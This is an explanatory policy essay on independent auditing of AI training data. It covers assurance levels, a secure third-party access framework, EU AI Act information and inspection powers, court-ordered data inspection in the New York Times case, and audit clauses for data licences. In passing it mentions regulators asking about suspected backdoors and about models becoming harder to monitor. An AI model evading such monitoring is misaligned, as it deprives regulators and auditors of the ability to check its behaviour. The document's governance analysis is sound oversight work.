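Brundage and colleagues' four assurance levels describe how much confidence an audit can justify. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them, and their conclusions are mainly about one system. Brundage and colleagues describe the first level as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI generally. At the second level, auditors use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at the organisation. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers and consider the third and fourth not yet feasible.

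Suppose a developer says that none of its purchased archives contains questions from a particular test. A low-assurance audit might check that the developer's description of its search makes sense. A more demanding one might rerun the search. At the highest level of assurance, the auditor would also have to confirm that the search covered every purchased archive, which is much harder.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and the AI industry. They propose standard terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and a body to supervise auditors, modelled on the one that oversees US accounting firms. Under their proposal, the public could get a redacted report, while the company's board and, in some cases, regulators would get the full one. Companies could correct factual errors but should not unduly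 influence the conclusions.

Deeper access also creates security risks. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, set six types of access against seven kinds of risk and give each combination a provisional severity rating. The types of access range from sending a model queries to examining its internals, training data, evaluation data and computing infrastructure. The risks are:

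- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
- bypassing its safeguards
- accidental exposure of information
- compromised login details
- access that persists when it should have ended

The framework comes from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, and draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts. It covers private evaluators and independent researchers, but not regulators or law enforcement. Google supported the project.

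Most of the seven risks concern the model and are less relevant to someone who only searches training text. An auditor who counts test questions in an email archive doesn't need access to the weights, so they have no opportunity to steal them. Accidental exposure matters more, and it might harm people outside the company. If the auditor's results included a mechanic's phone number, the mechanic would be harmed even if the developer lost nothing.

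Hurel and colleagues match the risks with technical, procedural and contractual safeguards, based on principles such as giving each person only the access they need and limiting how long it lasts. In a data audit, the developer could let the auditor search one archive for two weeks and receive only counts. The auditor could then look for known test questions, but could not find out whether other archives existed.

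Hurel and colleagues, like Brundage and colleagues, count training data as part of "white-box access". The term does not usually include training data, so an agreement that promises white-box access should say whether it covers the data.

### What the EU can demand

The AI Act lets the European Commission request information from providers and evaluate their models. *Article 91* allows it to request the documentation that providers have to keep, plus "any additional information" needed to assess whether they comply with the Act. Under Annex XI, that documentation includes the type and origin of the training data, how the provider obtained, selected and filtered it, and the number of data points. The Commission can therefore request considerably more than the public summary contains.

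The additional information could probably include a data licence. The Act requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and a contract with a newspaper is obvious evidence of whether they follow it. The case for requesting information about contamination is less straightforward, because the Act has no general rule against training on test questions. But providers must evaluate models with systemic risk, and a leaked test could make an evaluation worthless, so the Commission could reasonably ask those providers how they searched for leaks.

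The AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the information it has is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, for example after a warning from the AI Act's scientific panel. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission may then request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

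The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) set more detailed rules in July 2026. It lists several kinds of access, including source code, model weights, hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during use. Access may extend to everything the provider's own employees can reach. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging so that it can't see what the inspectors test.

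Training data is not on the list. A developer could argue that the power covers access to "the general-purpose AI model", and that a model's weights don't contain a copy of the dataset. The Commission could reply that the list is open-ended and that some employees can search the data. The Commission's argument seems stronger when the data is needed to explain a risk, such as a suspected backdoor, but the wording is ambiguous. In a copyright investigation, the Commission could avoid the dispute by using Article 91 to request the results of a search.

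The Commission chooses the inspectors and can appoint outside experts from a standing list, through an open call or from the scientific panel. It has to consider any contracts the experts have had with the provider being inspected, or with other providers, over at least the previous 12 months. This could make it harder to appoint METR or Apollo, which are among the few organisations with experience inside these companies. A provider can object that an expert doesn't meet the criteria, but the Commission decides.

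Confidentiality rules limit what the public learns. In formal proceedings, the Commission generally can't disclose business secrets, and it can ask companies to identify the passages they think contain them. A newspaper could get the same protection if it gave the Commission its licence agreement as evidence that a developer's account was false. If the Commission used the agreement in a case, the developer's outside lawyers and technical experts could normally read it in full, but they couldn't share it with the developer's staff.

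### The first requests

The reported dates of the Commission's first formal requests, from late August to September 1, 2026, are compatible. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, says the AI Office sent them on August 24. He is a lawyer who represents providers, so he has an interest in the subject but also a good view of what they received. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on August 26, says the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. The requests were already public when the Commission said on September 1 that it had sent them, in a statement reported by The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

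The accounts also differ slightly on what the requests covered. Euractiv reports that the Commission asked some of the most advanced developers about security and separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright, including some that had not published a training-content summary or had not answered informal copyright questions. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, quotes a spokesman who said the requests also concerned how companies train their models. None of these reports says that the Commission asked for a dataset or a licence.

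The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv that the European Commission wanted to know, among other things, how much access developers give outside evaluators and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations. If the Commission publishes the answers, they could show whether invited evaluators ever see training data.

According to Euractiv, if a company ignores a first request, the European Commission can send another, and the company risks a penalty only if it fails to answer that one too. The Commission describes informal technical discussions as its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers if those discussions are not enough.

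The Commission's next reported questions concerned safety incidents and monitoring rather than data. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a November report that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents and signs that new models are becoming harder to monitor. It also describes an open letter from three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories urge the EU to follow its information requests with model evaluations where necessary, and to build the capacity to check providers' claims instead of relying on their declarations.

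### Court-ordered inspection

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles without permission. During the case, OpenAI let the *Times* and other newspapers search its training data on two virtual machines that OpenAI controlled. The newspapers' lawyers told the court in November 2024 that they and their experts had already spent more than 150 hours searching the data that month.

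The newspapers also said that OpenAI's engineers had erased the programs and search results stored on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without the original folder structure and file names. The newspapers said they could therefore no longer use it to work out where OpenAI had used their articles to build its models. They had no reason to think the deletion was deliberate. OpenAI disputed their account and blamed a change to the machine's settings that the newspapers had requested.

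Any auditor who works on a developer's machines could have the same problem. Keeping a separate copy of the search programs would help, and the developer has little reason to object. The results are more sensitive because they may contain private text, but the auditor could keep a hash of each results file to detect later changes without revealing the text.

In a separate case in California, OpenAI and a group of authors agreed on stricter physical conditions. The authors' lawyers and experts could examine training data in a secured room at OpenAI's San Francisco office, on a computer without an internet connection. They could not bring in phones or cameras.

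In the *Times* case, the newspapers also wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles, so in May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep users' chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted. That duty ended for new conversations in September. In November 2025, she ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations from consumer accounts, and Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026.

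The newspapers wanted 120 million conversations, and OpenAI suggested a sample of 20 million. It later proposed to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations, arguing that nearly all the others had nothing to do with the case. The court rejected this proposal. Conversations that don't reproduce any articles can also be evidence, such as on whether OpenAI's use of the articles was fair.

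An auditor can learn more from a full sample than from search results. If one conversation in a million reproduced an article, a random sample of 20 million conversations would contain about 20 that did, and the newspapers could estimate the rate. If they had only search results, they would depend on OpenAI's search to find every close paraphrase.

The court relied on three safeguards: OpenAI handed over only a small part of its tens of billions of logs, it removed identifying details first, and a protective order limited who could read the logs and what they could do with them. OpenAI did not have to ask users for permission. The protective order matters even after de-identification, because someone who described her job, her illness and her town in one conversation may still be identifiable without her name.

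These logs record what ChatGPT said and are not a training dataset, although OpenAI may have trained on some of the conversations. The case shows that a court can give outsiders access to user data, but auditors can't learn from the case which chats were used to train a model.

Lawsuits are a poor substitute for regular audits. They are expensive, and the parties look for evidence that supports their own claims. A newspaper's experts search for its articles, not for leaked mathematics tests or a backdoor. A protective order can keep their findings secret, and if the case settles, most of those findings may never become public.

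### Two precedents for researcher access

Since October 29, 2025, Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act has let researchers apply for non-public data from very large online platforms and search engines to study systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content. The regulator in the country where the platform is based decides on each application. For many large platforms, this is the Irish regulator. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, be able to protect the data, and publish their results free of charge.

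A platform can ask the regulator to change a request only if it doesn't have the data or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must then suggest another way to provide the data or offer something equally useful. Unlike most AI evaluation agreements, these rules don't let a company refuse just because a question is embarrassing.

Platforms have been slow to comply with an older part of Article 40, which covers publicly accessible data. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had put researchers through burdensome procedures that often left them with partial or unreliable data. In December, it fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Act, including obstructing researchers. The right to non-public data is newer and requires more of companies, so they will probably resist it at least as much.

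Article 40 would not normally give a researcher access to a chatbot's training data, because it covers designated platforms and search engines. A similar rule for AI developers could let a regulator approve researchers and their questions while allowing the developer to keep the data on its own machines.

The US has much longer experience with confidential statistics. The first of its Federal Statistical Research Data Centers opened in 1994. These are secure rooms at about 30 universities and other institutions, where approved researchers analyse records that companies and individuals gave to the government in confidence. Researchers submit a project proposal, pass a background check and take a lifelong oath of confidentiality. Anyone who discloses the data can face up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. The data stays on government servers, and staff check all results before researchers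 can take them away.

Approval often takes many months, and researchers usually have to travel to a centre unless they have permission to work remotely. *How Does Data Access Shape Science?* (Nagaraj and Tranchero, 2023) compared economists in cities with and without a centre as the network grew. It found that a nearby centre helped empirical researchers publish more articles in leading journals, and that policy documents cited their work more often.

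AI audits could use the same kind of room, oath and check on results as statistical agencies, but the incentives would be different. A statistical agency has little to lose if an economist finds that wages fell, while a developer that checks its auditor's results could lose a lawsuit because of them. A third party would be better placed to check the results, with instructions to remove private text but not unfavourable conclusions. Waiting many months for access would also be a bigger problem for AI audits, because a developer might replace the model before the audit began.

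### What licensors and users would have to permit

A regulator or court can usually override a confidentiality clause, and many contracts already allow disclosure that the law requires. Invited auditors cannot override these clauses, so a developer that lets METR search a licensed archive could breach its contract with the newspaper that supplied it, even if both companies would benefit from the audit. The simplest solution is to permit audits in the licence.

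Well-established audit clauses in other contracts could serve as models for training-data deals. Book contracts often let authors send an accountant to examine the publisher's sales records. Under Article 28 of the GDPR, a company that processes personal data on another's behalf must agree to audits by that other company or an auditor it appoints. This duty would not usually apply to a developer training its own model, because the developer normally decides how to use the data. Both kinds of audit protect a party to the contract, whereas an independent AI audit might protect the public or a person whose messages are in the data.

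Most training-data licences are secret, so it is hard to know whether any of them contains a clause for independent audits. The reported terms of the News Corp, Wiley and HarperCollins deals don't include one. Among the documented deals, the Spirit Airlines sale comes closest to having one, but its independent assessor's role ends before training.

For the regional newspaper's 10,000 interviews, a clause could be fairly short. This one is invented for illustration:

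> The developer may let an independent auditor, bound by confidentiality, search the interviews on the developer's own systems and test any model trained on them. The auditor may publish counts, methods and conclusions, but not names or more than 50 consecutive words from an interview. The auditor may try to identify people only to test whether the data protects them. Before deleting the interviews, the developer will make a searchable index and keep it for five years.

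The first sentence settles who counts as an authorised user. The second lets an auditor show that a model memorized a passage without republishing the interview. The third makes an exception to the kind of ban on identification that Google accepted for the Spirit data. The last allows membership queries after the licence ends, though the newspaper may worry that a detailed index would let someone reconstruct the text. A list of hashes would reduce that risk but find only exact matches.

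The clause permits an audit without requiring one. To require one, the newspaper would have to add terms that oblige the developer to allow an audit once a year, state who pays, and prevent the developer from rejecting every auditor the newspaper suggests. Developers would probably resist these terms more than a clause that only permits audits. A small newspaper has little power to insist, but a standard clause backed by a publishers' association or a large insurer might be harder to refuse.

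User conversations would need different terms. A developer could state in its privacy policy that approved auditors may run searches on chats and receive only totals, and could let users opt out. An opt-out could make the sample less representative, because users who object to audits may differ from those who don't. A user also can't give permission on behalf of everyone she mentions. If an employee pastes her employer's contract into a chat, auditors would need to protect the text even if she had agreed to the audit, because her agreement doesn't bind her employer.

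New clauses also don't cover data that developers already have. A newspaper still in business can agree to amend its contract, perhaps in return for learning how often the model repeats its articles, but a failed company may have no one left who can sign an amendment. The best time to add an audit clause for company records is therefore before the bankruptcy court approves the sale, while the seller, the employees and the judge can still influence the terms.
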